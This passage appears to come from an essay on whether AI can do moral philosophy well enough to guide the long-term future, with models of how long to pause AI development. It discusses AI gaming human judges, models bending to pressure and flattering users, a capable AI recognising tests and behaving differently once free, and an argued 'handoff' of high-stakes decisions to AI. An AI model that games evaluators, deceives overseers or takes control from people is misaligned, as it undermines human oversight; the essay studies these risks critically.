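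- Humans already know things they cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after they pass beyond the edge of the visible universe. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, and some philosophical ability came with their general intelligence. Developers who deliberately train AI to think clearly should be able to do better.
- A world with superintelligence would have an enormous supply of intellectual labour, some of which could go into designing better ways to get philosophy out of AI.

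The comparison with humans is most convincing for claims that almost everyone accepts. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability, but other philosophers are just as confident of a different answer. If humans know the answers only to the easier questions, their example is weak evidence that AI could resolve population ethics.

Some philosophical questions may be answerable only by a conscious being. An AI that cannot feel pain, for example, might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI learns many human intuitions from its training data, and that if consciousness is necessary, people should build conscious AI to do the moral reasoning. But developers would then have to create minds with moral claims of their own before anyone had worked out how to treat them.

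The 60 per cent figure is only the chance that such an AI is possible, with no date specified. If there were a 50 per cent chance that developers would build a possible AI of this kind in time, and then a 50 per cent chance that the people in power would act on its answers, the overall chance of success would be 15 per cent.

Bentham's Bulldog places current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students at philosophical reasoning, and expects them to improve. If they became only somewhat better than the best human philosophers, they would make sensible decisions but probably still miss most of the value of the future, because the best human philosophers are far from agreeing on the answers and slightly better ones might be too.

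Superintelligence might also become good at philosophy without any special effort, as humans did. But careful reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, so if it began with the wrong moral intuitions, its moral views could end up consistent but still wrong.

### A ladder of AI judges

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways of training AI to do better than its teachers. One is a ladder, in which each generation of AI judges the next:

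1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to improve the systems.
2. The result is an AI somewhat better than the people who graded it, because it is easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it. Many people can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write like him.
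3. That AI grades the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers build several such ladders from different AI systems. People trust the answers on which the systems at the top agree.

The first step could fail if graders reward arguments that merely impress them. The second could fail if the ability to recognise good philosophy runs out at some level. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be surprising if this happened abruptly. But Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for a podcast, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan needs, according to Forethought's notes on the interview. They also discussed whether people could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than any human.

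Errors can also accumulate across generations of AI. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of judging its successor well enough, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only 60 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, that figure rises to 90 per cent.

Comparing the conclusions of several AI systems would catch some of their errors, but only if the systems make different mistakes. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six companies a survey with 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life. The models agreed on about half of the positions. However, they had learned from much of the same data by similar methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

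The systems might also disagree. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian could reason equally well from different starting points, in which case better reasoning would never resolve their disagreement. People would then have to choose between the systems or negotiate a compromise.

### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, one of the three writers of *AGI and Lock-in*, proposed the plan that Bentham's Bulldog considers the most promising. It has three steps:

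1. Developers train several superintelligent systems to follow different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to simple theories and another to how well a theory fits the data. They might also differ in how far they trust intuitions about particular cases.
2. The developers test all of them on questions with answers that people can check, such as problems in mathematics and forecasts of future events.
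3. People put the uncheckable questions to the systems that did best, perhaps combining the answers of several.

The plan does not require anyone to judge philosophy. Its main weakness is the last step, because a method that works for physics may not work for ethics. An AI could be very good at forecasting and still have poor moral intuitions, and the tests would not reveal this. If two systems both answered 99 per cent of the checkable questions correctly, but one accepted the total view of population ethics and the other a critical-level view, the tests would give no reason to prefer either.

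A test closer to philosophy might help. Developers could train an AI only on texts from before philosophers abandoned a popular theory, such as the sense-datum theory of perception, and see whether it finds the objections on its own. But success would only show that the AI could anticipate what philosophers came to believe, and they may have been wrong to change their minds.

Shulman's plan needs superintelligence from the start, and the ladder needs increasingly capable AI, so a complete ban would prevent both. Both would fit better with Bostrom's pause between building a system and deploying it, if developers could safely question the system while keeping it out of general use.

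### What a computer can check

Mathematics shows how much easier it would be for AI to do philosophy if philosophers could reliably check answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take 16 years. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

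Nobody had to trust Claude's judgement or understand all of its reasoning. If an AI announced the correct theory of population ethics, people couldn't verify it in the same way. A computer could check whether the theory followed from its premises, and AI may well speed up the parts of philosophy that consist of proofs. But the existing proofs in population ethics don't establish which attractive premise to give up, and Lean can't determine that either.

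In an online discussion, one participant argued that checking an answer should be far easier than finding it in any field, so people could still follow much of what AI discovered. Another gave chess as a counterexample, since checking that a move is best can be as hard as finding it. A philosophical argument may be similarly hard to check if it is sound only when it holds up after every objection, every reply to those objections, and so on. If each argument prompts three responses, the tenth round alone contains about 59,000 responses.

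The first participant replied that endless argument and counterargument would not amount to useful progress anyway. That is a reasonable standard, but a government considering whether to accept an AI's moral theory would still have to decide when it had considered enough objections. A third participant suggested that even the cleverest humans might be unable to understand the AI's argument. If other AI systems all endorsed it, people might have little choice but to go along with it.

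### Dai's worry that wisdom will lag

Dai's main objection to both relying on AI philosophers and training them is that human judgement is currently the only way to assess philosophical progress, and it may be easier for an AI to exploit the weaknesses of that judgement than to make real progress. Dai compares this to a familiar problem with using language models as judges in training, where the trained model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well. The order and wording of moral questions influence philosophers' answers, so an AI rewarded for their approval would have plenty of weaknesses to exploit.

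Human judgement is also slow. Researchers building one collection of philosophical arguments needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate each short example. At ten minutes each, a million such arguments would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. AI could write a million arguments quickly, so either humans would read only a small sample or other AI systems would have to do most of the judging.

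Wei Dai has warned for several years that AI could be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy compared with its other abilities. One writer sympathetic to this worry imagines people with the technology of 1960 whose philosophy has not advanced since 1460. Training requires huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and these fields have little of either. Nobody knows how to score a theory of metaethics the way tests can score a program within seconds. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to automate science and engineering than philosophy.

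How far AI's progress in philosophy and science would diverge depends partly on how different the two fields are. The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, methods that automate mathematics and physics might also automate philosophy. Dai replies that science has at least a rough formal theory of ideal reasoning, Solomonoff induction, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses according to how simple they are and how well they predict the data. He challenges those who agree with Williamson to produce something comparable for philosophy.

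Another critic of Williamson's view thought that the label "science" mattered less than the consequences of error. An AI that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at practical tasks, but one that adopted a false moral view might run into no obstacle. This seems the more important difference, though it is a matter of degree. Some mistakes in decision theory would lose an AI money or leave it worse off in bargaining, so developers could detect them.

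Dai has also pointed out that AI could accelerate philosophy much more than science, because waiting for experiments may slow scientific and technological progress but would not slow philosophical and strategic thinking. Dai was unsure what followed from this. Without experiments to check its work, an AI could also go wrong quickly, so speed is mainly useful once people can judge the results.

### How good current models are

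In one experiment, philosophy scholars and students already rate AI's answers above professors'. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, recruited 16 participants in 2023 and followed them for three years, during which four dropped out. Each year the participants wrote questions that they thought would distinguish humans from AI. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and a language model answered all of them. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

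| Year | Model | AI's average score | Professors' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the AI scored higher on all six rated qualities. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet in interviews the same participants had become more convinced that AI could not really philosophise. One said that it always worked within a given framework and never questioned that framework.

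The sample was small, and the professors may not have tried very hard, since each participant received only 40 yuan a year, or about six dollars. AI is also better suited to short answers than to the years of work that go into a new theory. The result is still a problem for the ladder. Either the AI was better and the participants could not accept it, or they gave high marks to polished writing that they did not consider good philosophy.

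Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested language models' ability to judge arguments, which is closer to what the ladder requires. They collected 951 criticisms of positions in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, rated how well each criticism worked, and then asked language models to rate the same criticisms.

One position in the collection claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because a statement about what someone believes is a statement of fact. The three human raters scored the criticism 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, while Claude Opus 4 called it excellent and gave it 0.9.

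GPT-5 did best of the models. On criticisms that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's by a weighted average of 0.14, and GPT-5's by 0.21. When GPT-5 ranked criticisms of the same position, its error was a little under half that of random guessing. The comparison depends heavily on Cooper, who rated nearly every example. GPT-5 is also more than a year old now, so current models may well have closed the gap.

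The study offers some support for the ladder's first step. After discussion, the human raters largely agreed on how strong a criticism was, even in a case where they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. People can therefore grade reasoning without first settling the question, although a small team with similar interests may agree more easily than philosophers in general.

The evidence on Shulman's plan is mixed. More capable models were also better at judging arguments, which suggests that some ability carries over from subjects where answers can be checked. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, and made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. Cooper and colleagues guess that this is because developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and the benefit does not extend to philosophy.

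Neither experiment shows whether AI can discover philosophical truths that humans have missed. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared the views of real physicists and philosophers of science on 30 statements with those of language models playing their parts. The averages differed by 8.4 percentage points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The imitation is impressive, but an AI that reproduced human opinion perfectly would also reproduce human disagreements.

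### Whether models' moral judgements are stable

An AI philosopher should change its mind when it hears a good argument, but not when someone merely pressures it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested this with nine models and 972,000 responses. After recording a model's answer to a question, they told it that experts or most people favoured one option, without giving any reasons. They pressured it sometimes towards the benchmark's official answer and sometimes away from it.

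On factual questions, the models corrected 40 per cent of their wrong answers under strong pressure and abandoned 32 per cent of their right ones, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. On moral questions, both figures were 37 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step made them give way more often, whether they were being pushed towards the right answer or the wrong one.

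The moral result is less damning than it looks, because the models' initial moral answers matched the official ones only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing on questions with two options. A model that was guessing would have no basis for telling helpful pressure from harmful pressure. The experiment also included no model stronger than GPT-4o, which is now very old. But the models with more factual knowledge were no better at resisting bad moral advice, so there is little reason to assume that general progress will fix the problem.

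Newer models seem to yield more selectively. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented an argument for a different answer. If the new answer was at most two points from the model's own, the models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards it. If it was at least four points away, they moved only 7 to 24 per cent of the way. This difference persisted after adjusting for how persuasive the arguments were, but it mostly disappeared on factual questions.

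This is how people often respond to unfamiliar views, but it is a poor way to search for the truth, because the correct moral theory may be far from where an AI starts. It might also let someone lead a model to an extreme position through a series of small steps, although Wang and Koch tested only single arguments. In another experiment, they had a model discuss a dilemma with three copies of itself. The more capable models kept their position against a majority but changed it when all three copies opposed them. AI systems on parallel ladders should therefore reach their conclusions separately before anyone counts their agreement as evidence.

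Models also tell people what they want to hear. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5, were more agreeable or noncommittal when replying to people about their behaviour than when assessing the same behaviour independently. Instructions can also have a large effect. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their models a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care, more than half of the positions in the survey shifted.

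If the same AI gives different moral answers to different people, consulting it will not bring them closer to agreement. One participant in a discussion of AI advisers wondered what answers about philosophy Elon Musk was getting from Grok, his company's model. Developers could reduce the problem by having the AI assess each question without information about who asked it, but users might prefer a product that agreed with them.

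### Handing the decisions to AI

Even a reliable AI philosopher would achieve little if nobody followed its advice. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, expects people to ignore answers they dislike and concludes that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions itself, an arrangement called a handoff. The AI systems in charge would revise their values as they reflect, rather than preserve the moral views of today's humans.

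The essay argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. It could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid change. Humans might keep the resources near Earth while AI decided what to do with the rest of space. If there are no moral facts to discover, the AI could act as a parliament of the theories people would hold after careful reflection, with seats in proportion to their support.

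Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on such a compromise would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best one, and that a future without any moral guidance would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise. An unguided future would then be worth less than 1 per cent of the best, so handing over control would be better than an unguided future even if it had only a 2 per cent chance of producing the best future and otherwise led to extinction. The argument therefore depends mostly on these guesses, which in turn depend on what earlier sections called a fussy view of value. On an easygoing view, an unguided future could be nearly as good as the best, and the same gamble would be reckless.

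The proposal sets demanding conditions for a handoff. People should first have strong evidence that the AI is not scheming against them, and it should have proved itself on smaller decisions, such as running a company. It should also be intelligent enough for the decisions it takes over and have stable preferences that change only for good reasons. The experiments on moral pressure suggest that present models lack such preferences.

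One condition is that the AI should be good at philosophy, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers to find out whether it is. But participants in Meng and colleagues' experiment gave AI higher marks than they gave professors while denying that it could do philosophy at all, so it is unclear what such a survey would establish. Requiring an AI to change its values only for good reasons raises the same difficulty, because someone has to know which reasons are good.

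The essay compares a handoff to electing representatives. Voters can remove representatives they regret choosing, but people might be unable to remove a superintelligence. A reversible handoff would be safer if the AI turned out to have bad values, but people might also reverse it as soon as the AI reached a correct conclusion they disliked. Forethought's podcast notes describe a similar problem in training. If developers reject moral conclusions that seem weird, they may end up with an AI whose values are respectable and mediocre.

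### Stopping at human-level AI

Developers could also stop once AI was roughly as capable as human researchers, and use it to study the remaining questions before building anything stronger. MacAskill favours slowing down at around this point. People would still make the decisions. AI would also speed up medical research, so this pause would cause fewer deaths than a complete halt.

Ten thousand copies of an AI that worked at a human pace would do as much work in about eight weeks as fifty philosophers in thirty years. But the copies would share the same blind spots, so they might be more like one philosopher with a great deal of time than ten thousand different philosophers. People would also need much longer than eight weeks to read and discuss the results.

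MacAskill wants developers to train AI for philosophical work and build the tools it needs, so that it can start months earlier. He also wants leaders to be ready to listen to the results. Dai thinks this could backfire badly, because people are overconfident and might mistake persuasive answers for progress. He also asks what happens if leaders cannot or should not trust the answers.

Dai would still use AI in some circumstances. He has suggested ending a first pause only when researchers know how to build aligned AI that is good at philosophy and strategy, which would make later pauses much easier. If no pause were possible, he would prioritize good strategic advice from AI over help with philosophy, since humans are terrible at strategy too. Someone with a billion dollars to spend could begin by asking the AI what to ask it. The AI might even recommend a pause, but people would again have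 to decide whether to believe it.

A pause at human-level AI would also be harder to maintain than a halt today. Companies would own systems able to do AI research, and throughout the pause they would be tempted to use them to build better ones. Inspectors would have to determine whether thousands of AIs were doing philosophy or AI engineering, when both kinds of work could run on the same chips.

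### Whether unsolved metaphilosophy can justify a pause

In July 2026, participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether metaphilosophy was a good enough reason to hold AI back. One critic of Dai accepted that some people should work on it but thought he had defined the problem far too broadly. There may be no correct method for every philosophical question, and people could use the lack of one to justify a very damaging pause without showing why it was needed. The critic thought that securing 80 or 90 per cent of the future's value, through a mixture of philosophy, politics and trade between people with different values, would be much easier than securing all of it.

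The main reply was that people should spread their efforts across several approaches, including at least one full-time researcher on metaphilosophy. Existing plans may rest on mistaken assumptions about what good reasoning is, and anyone who narrows the problem too early will probably keep them. This is a good argument for funding the research but a much weaker one for a pause, because a researcher's salary is a trivial expense, while a long pause could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths.

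Elsewhere, Dai illustrated the need for better metaphilosophy with a superintelligence that sincerely tries to serve its user while the world changes very fast. It has to decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats, whether to modify itself and how to protect the user from manipulation. The user may not be good enough at philosophy to guide it, and it may be unable to predict what the user would conclude after years of thought. A wrong decision could lose most of the value of the future.

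This partly meets the critic's demand, since it identifies decisions that an AI might have to make soon after launch. It does not show that researchers must fully understand philosophical reasoning before then. They might only need an AI that recognises when a decision depends on an unsettled philosophical question and avoids permanent commitments in such cases. Researchers could test for that ability before launch, for example by giving the AI simulated negotiations in which a clever but unsound argument favours an irreversible deal. A pause that ended when AI passed such tests would have a clearer endpoint than one that lasted until philosophers had solved metaphilosophy. But competition could still force the AI to commit before it was ready, and a sufficiently capable AI might recognise the tests and behave differently once it was free to act.

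## How long a delay the gains could justify

How long a delay should last depends on how quickly the gains from waiting grow compared with the losses. The waiting times below are illustrations calculated by putting assumed rates into simple formulas, not published forecasts.

### Whether the second decade adds as much as the first

In an online exchange with Dai, MacAskill argued that the value of slowing AI down rises at most logarithmically with the time available. If the rise is logarithmic, each doubling of the time adds the same value, so stretching the period of fastest AI progress from six months to a year would be worth as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and would be far easier to achieve. MacAskill suspects that the gains shrink even faster, because research on most problems has diminishing returns and more time adds nothing once a problem is completely solved. Even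 a short slowdown also keeps events from taking people by surprise.

The limit on total gains only shows that they must shrink eventually. Dai replied that they could grow for some time first if a good future depends on solving several problems. His example uses the function

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

which can stand for the chance that philosophers have solved a particular problem after x years. The chance starts at 50 per cent, and the chance of failure halves every decade. With one problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 12.5. If there are four such problems and philosophers must solve them all, the chance of success is f(x) to the fourth power. The first decade then adds 25.4 points and the second 27.0. The table extends the example to ten problems.

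| Problems to solve | Chance at the start | First decade adds | Second decade adds | Third decade adds | Fourth decade adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.0 points | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 25.4 points | 27.0 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.5 points | 20.7 | 26.1 | 20.4 |

In this example, each year of delay adds more than the previous year as long as the expected number of unsolved problems is above one. With four problems, that number starts at two and falls to one after ten years. With ten problems, it takes about 23 years to fall to one.

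The result depends on the problems being independent. If solving one made the rest easy, four problems would behave much like one. Nobody knows how many problems there are. If one, four and ten are equally likely, the first three decades add an average of 19, 20 and 17 points. The total gain therefore rises in nearly a straight line, and a thirty-year delay gains about thirty times as much as a one-year delay. This is much more favorable to long delays than MacAskill's curve, but it also means that a short pause gains about as much per year as a long one.

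Dai also expects human enhancement to make later years more productive, because each generation of more intelligent people could speed up the work as it grew up. This helps only if the problems are still unsolved by then. In Dai's example, the chance that philosophers fail to solve a single problem halves every decade and is down to 9 per cent after 25 years, before the first enhanced children have finished their education. If it halved every century, it would still be 42 per cent after 25 years, and the enhanced generation would have much more to contribute. Enhancement is therefore a reason for a long delay mainly if ordinary philosophers are slow.

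Dai's remaining reason is that humanity may reach a threshold of good judgement and coordination at which it could make a nearly optimal decision about AI, such as keeping it on hold until the overall risk is acceptable. The last year of work before that threshold would be extremely valuable. But if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next century, each year has the same 1 per cent chance of reaching it, so the expected gains again grow by the same amount each year. And a world that could agree on and enforce a delay of several decades may already have crossed the threshold.

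Dai added that his case for a long pause does not depend on the shape of the curve, because the risks might stay unacceptably high without such a pause. MacAskill objected to aiming for an acceptable level of risk and preferred to ask how much good each effort would do. MacAskill's approach seems better here, because how much risk is acceptable depends on what people would lose by waiting for it to fall further.

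### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's timing model takes the go/no-go model that produced the 97 per cent threshold and adds the option of launching later. As in that model, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before a launch and after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt).

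The best launch date follows from comparing what the average person gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. If the risk is currently P, waiting has three effects, which we can express as yearly rates:

1. The risk falls by rP. A successful launch gives people 1/m₁ years of life, so this gains them rP/m₁ years.
2. They live through the year of waiting, which adds one year.
3. A share m₀ of them die before the launch. Each loses the (1 − P)/m₁ years that launching would have offered on average.

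Waiting is worthwhile as long as

rP/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and rearranging gives

P > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to the value on the right, and launch at once if it is already lower. The table uses Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 before launch and 1/1,400 after.

| r | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
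|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2.4% | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19% | 4 months | 9.5 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 17 years |

Bostrom's own table has similar figures, apart from one mistake. It gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year. A commenter who recalculated that figure got about 31.4 years, which agrees with the formula.

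With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait is longest when progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If r is 1, researchers remove most of the risk within three years, and little remains to wait for. If r is 0.01, a year's delay lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. During that year, 2.5 per cent of people die, and each of them loses a 50 per cent chance of a very long life. This lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by 1.25 percentage points, so waiting does more harm than good. At this slow rate, people in this model would accept a risk of nearly 50 per cent because they would probably die before it became much smaller.

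This matters for philosophy, where progress may be very slow. Bostrom's later versions also show that the results are least reliable when progress is that slow. He adds three assumptions in turn, and the next table shows how each changes the wait if the starting risk is 50 per cent.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 3.9 years | 9.4 years | None |
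| People discount later years by 3% a year | 3.9 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 3.2 years | 6.7 years | None |
| Each extra year of life also counts for less | 3.6 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

If safety improves quickly, the wait is between three and four years under all of these assumptions. If it improves slowly, the wait is zero without discounting, 29 years with discounting, and zero again if life after the launch is also twice as good. Discounting lengthens the wait because it makes a life of many centuries less attractive compared with the years people would have had anyway. Doubling the quality of life after the launch restores most of that attraction.

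The size of the medical benefit matters too, but mainly if it is small. Raising the figure from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the wait only from 9.5 years to 9.2. If superintelligence would add 20 years to people's lives, the wait would be 20 years for an r of 0.1 and 74 years for an r of 0.01. In the model, 84 per cent of the people alive at the start would be dead after 74 years, so for that group as a whole the delay would be little better than never launching.

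### Mistakes that leave living people well off

Like the go/no-go model, the timing model counts only launches that kill everyone as failures. To include philosophical mistakes that leave people alive, we can replace P with the expected share of living people's benefit that a launch would lose. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a mistake that would make their lives half as good, that share is 25 per cent.

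With an r of 0.1, people should still launch when the loss has fallen to 19 per cent, but the loss now starts at 25 per cent instead of 50, so the wait shrinks from 9.5 years to 2.5. If the mistake would make their lives only a tenth worse, the loss starts at 5 per cent and they should launch at once. If it would do them no harm, the person-affecting view gives no reason to wait, however much of the distant future the mistake would ruin.

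Most people care somewhat about what happens after they die. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of AI killing everyone starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a selfish person would wait eight months and could expect to live 1,120 years. The more generous person would wait 11 years and could expect to live 1,008. The longer wait reduces the risk from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

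The same sacrifice delayed every launch date in Bostrom's simplest table by at least four years, and often by ten to twenty. But these people choose to give up a tenth of their lives, whereas under a real delay some would lose everything and others almost nothing.

### Waiting on behalf of future generations

Bostrom summarises a simple model that Binder published in 2021. It looks at the same choice from the impersonal view. In this model, waiting makes the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to the background hazard, h, for longer. The best time to launch is when the annual proportional increase in the chance of success equals h.

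Binder treated a launch as either a complete success or extinction. To cover philosophical mistakes as well, let L be the share of the future's value that people should expect a launch to lose, and suppose it falls at rate r. Waiting then gains rL a year, and background catastrophes lose h(1 − L). The gain is larger until L has fallen to

h/(r + h)

If L starts at 50 per cent, h is 0.001 and r is 0.01, people should wait 170 years, until L falls to about 9 per cent. If r is only 0.001, they should launch at once. The table compares the two views, both with a starting loss of 50 per cent. In the column for living people, the loss is a risk of death.

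| r | Living people only | Future generations, hazard 0.1% a year | Future generations, hazard 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 years | 6.2 years | 8.5 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 39 years | 62 years |
| 0.01 | None | 170 years | 390 years |
| 0.001 | None | None | 1,700 years |

If progress is fast, the two views nearly agree, and people who care only about the living should accept a pause of a few years. If progress is slow, the best delay can range from zero to many centuries, depending on a background hazard that forecasters disagree about.

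Chalmers's optimistic assumption about philosophy suggests a low value for r. If half of philosophers were wrong about the big questions of 1809, and 10 to 20 percentage points fewer were wrong two centuries later, the share in error fell by 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a year. These figures measure the share of philosophers in error, not the share of the future that a launch would lose, but nobody has a better measure.

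Even when the best wait is very long, a shorter one may achieve little. With a hazard of 0.01 per cent and an r of 0.001, the best wait of 1,700 years would raise the expected value of the future from 50 to 77 per cent of the best possible, but waiting thirty years would raise it to only 51.3 per cent. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent and an r of 0.01, thirty years would raise it to 61 per cent and a century to 74. Most of the benefit of the best wait, 170 years in this case, would come in the first hundred years.

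MacAskill's logarithmic curve can also support a long delay. If launching after six months leads to a future worth 50 per cent of the best possible one, and each doubling of that time adds 2 percentage points, the best total wait is about 46 years at an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent. Waiting that long has an expected value of 60 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for waiting two years. MacAskill is right that the first few doublings bring the easiest gains, but people who could safely continue the delay would still have a reason to do so. If each year of waiting lost 2.5 per cent of the value, as in Bostrom's model of living people, the best wait would be about two years.

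### Several problems and unreliable agreements

Dai's curve for a single problem is the same as Bostrom's risk curve with a starting risk of 50 per cent and an r of about 0.07. Putting Dai's example into both models shows how much the number of problems matters, if failing to solve even one of them would ruin the launch:

| Problems to solve | Wait for living people | Wait for future generations, hazard 0.1% a year |
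|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 51 years |
| 4 | 26 years | 71 years |
| 10 | 39 years | 84 years |

More problems make a longer wait worthwhile partly because an early launch is so unlikely to succeed that people lose little by postponing it. But a launch after partial progress may still be worth something. Suppose a future with any of ten problems unsolved is worth 30, one with all of them solved is worth 100, and each year of waiting loses 1 per cent of the expected value. A four-year delay would lower the expected value from 30 to 29, but a forty-year delay would raise it to 54. Governments that judged the delay after four years only by its results so far would end it, even though it was about to become worthwhile.

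All of these waits assume that the delay holds. In the earlier example of a race, a rival's launch led to a future worth 30 on average, compared with 50 for the careful developer, so being overtaken lost 40 per cent of the value. If an agreement has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and a rival then launches at once, the expected loss is another 0.4 per cent a year. We can add this to the background hazard:

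- With no chance of collapse, a hazard of 0.1 per cent, an r of 0.01 and a starting loss of 50 per cent, the best wait is 170 years.
- With a 1 per cent yearly chance of collapse, it is about 40 years.
- With a 2 per cent chance, it is about five years.
- With a 5 per cent chance, people should launch at once.

Faster philosophical progress would make an unreliable agreement more useful. If r were 0.1, a delay with a 5 per cent yearly chance of collapse would still be worth keeping for about 11 years. These figures assume that the rival's system benefits from the philosophy done during the delay as much as the careful developer's would. If the rival ignored that work, more value would be lost in a collapse, so the best delays would be shorter.

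### A short pause after the system exists

The calculations so far assume that progress is steady. In another version of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety research advances fastest just after developers have built the system. Phase 1 is the time before that, and Phase 2 is the pause before general deployment. Phase 2 has four parts:

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
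| 2a | About four months | 70% |
| 2b | One year | 25% |
| 2c | Five years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | Indefinite | 2% |

Over the first 1.3 years of the pause, the risk falls by about 48 per cent. At Phase 1's rate of 5 per cent a year, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers need five years to build the system (Phase 1), and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year during Phase 1 and part 2c. The best pause after they build the system is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and five years if it starts at 95 per cent. Bostrom then supposes that developers can also shorten Phase 1. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, they should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. With a starting risk of 80 per cent or more, being able to shorten Phase 1 does not make the best launch date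 any earlier.

A lower death rate during the pause would justify a longer one. If developers could build the system today with a starting risk of 50 per cent, and medicine then cut everyone's yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400 without a full launch, Bostrom's best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate of 1.5 per cent, it would be almost 15 years. This strengthens the case for using a supervised system for medicine during the pause.

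Some philosophical work would also become easier once the system existed. Researchers could see how it bargains with other AI systems, whether clever but unsound arguments change its goals, and how its advice affects people's values. They might also look for signs of consciousness, although they would still need a theory of what to look for. But they would learn little from inspecting a finished system about infinite value or which premise to give up in population ethics. Rapid progress on those questions would have to come from the AI's own philosophical work.

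Even a modest chance of such a burst would matter a lot if ordinary philosophy is slow. At an r of 0.001, philosophers would need about 650 years to reduce the expected loss by 48 per cent. If a 1.3-year pause had a 10 per cent chance of achieving the same reduction with AI's help, it would lower a starting loss of 50 per cent by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Thirty years of ordinary philosophy would lower it by only 1.5 points. However, the AI might also persuade people of mistaken answers. An equal chance that it raised the loss from 50 to 74 per cent would cancel the benefit, so a short pause is better only if people can tell good philosophy from bad somewhat reliably.

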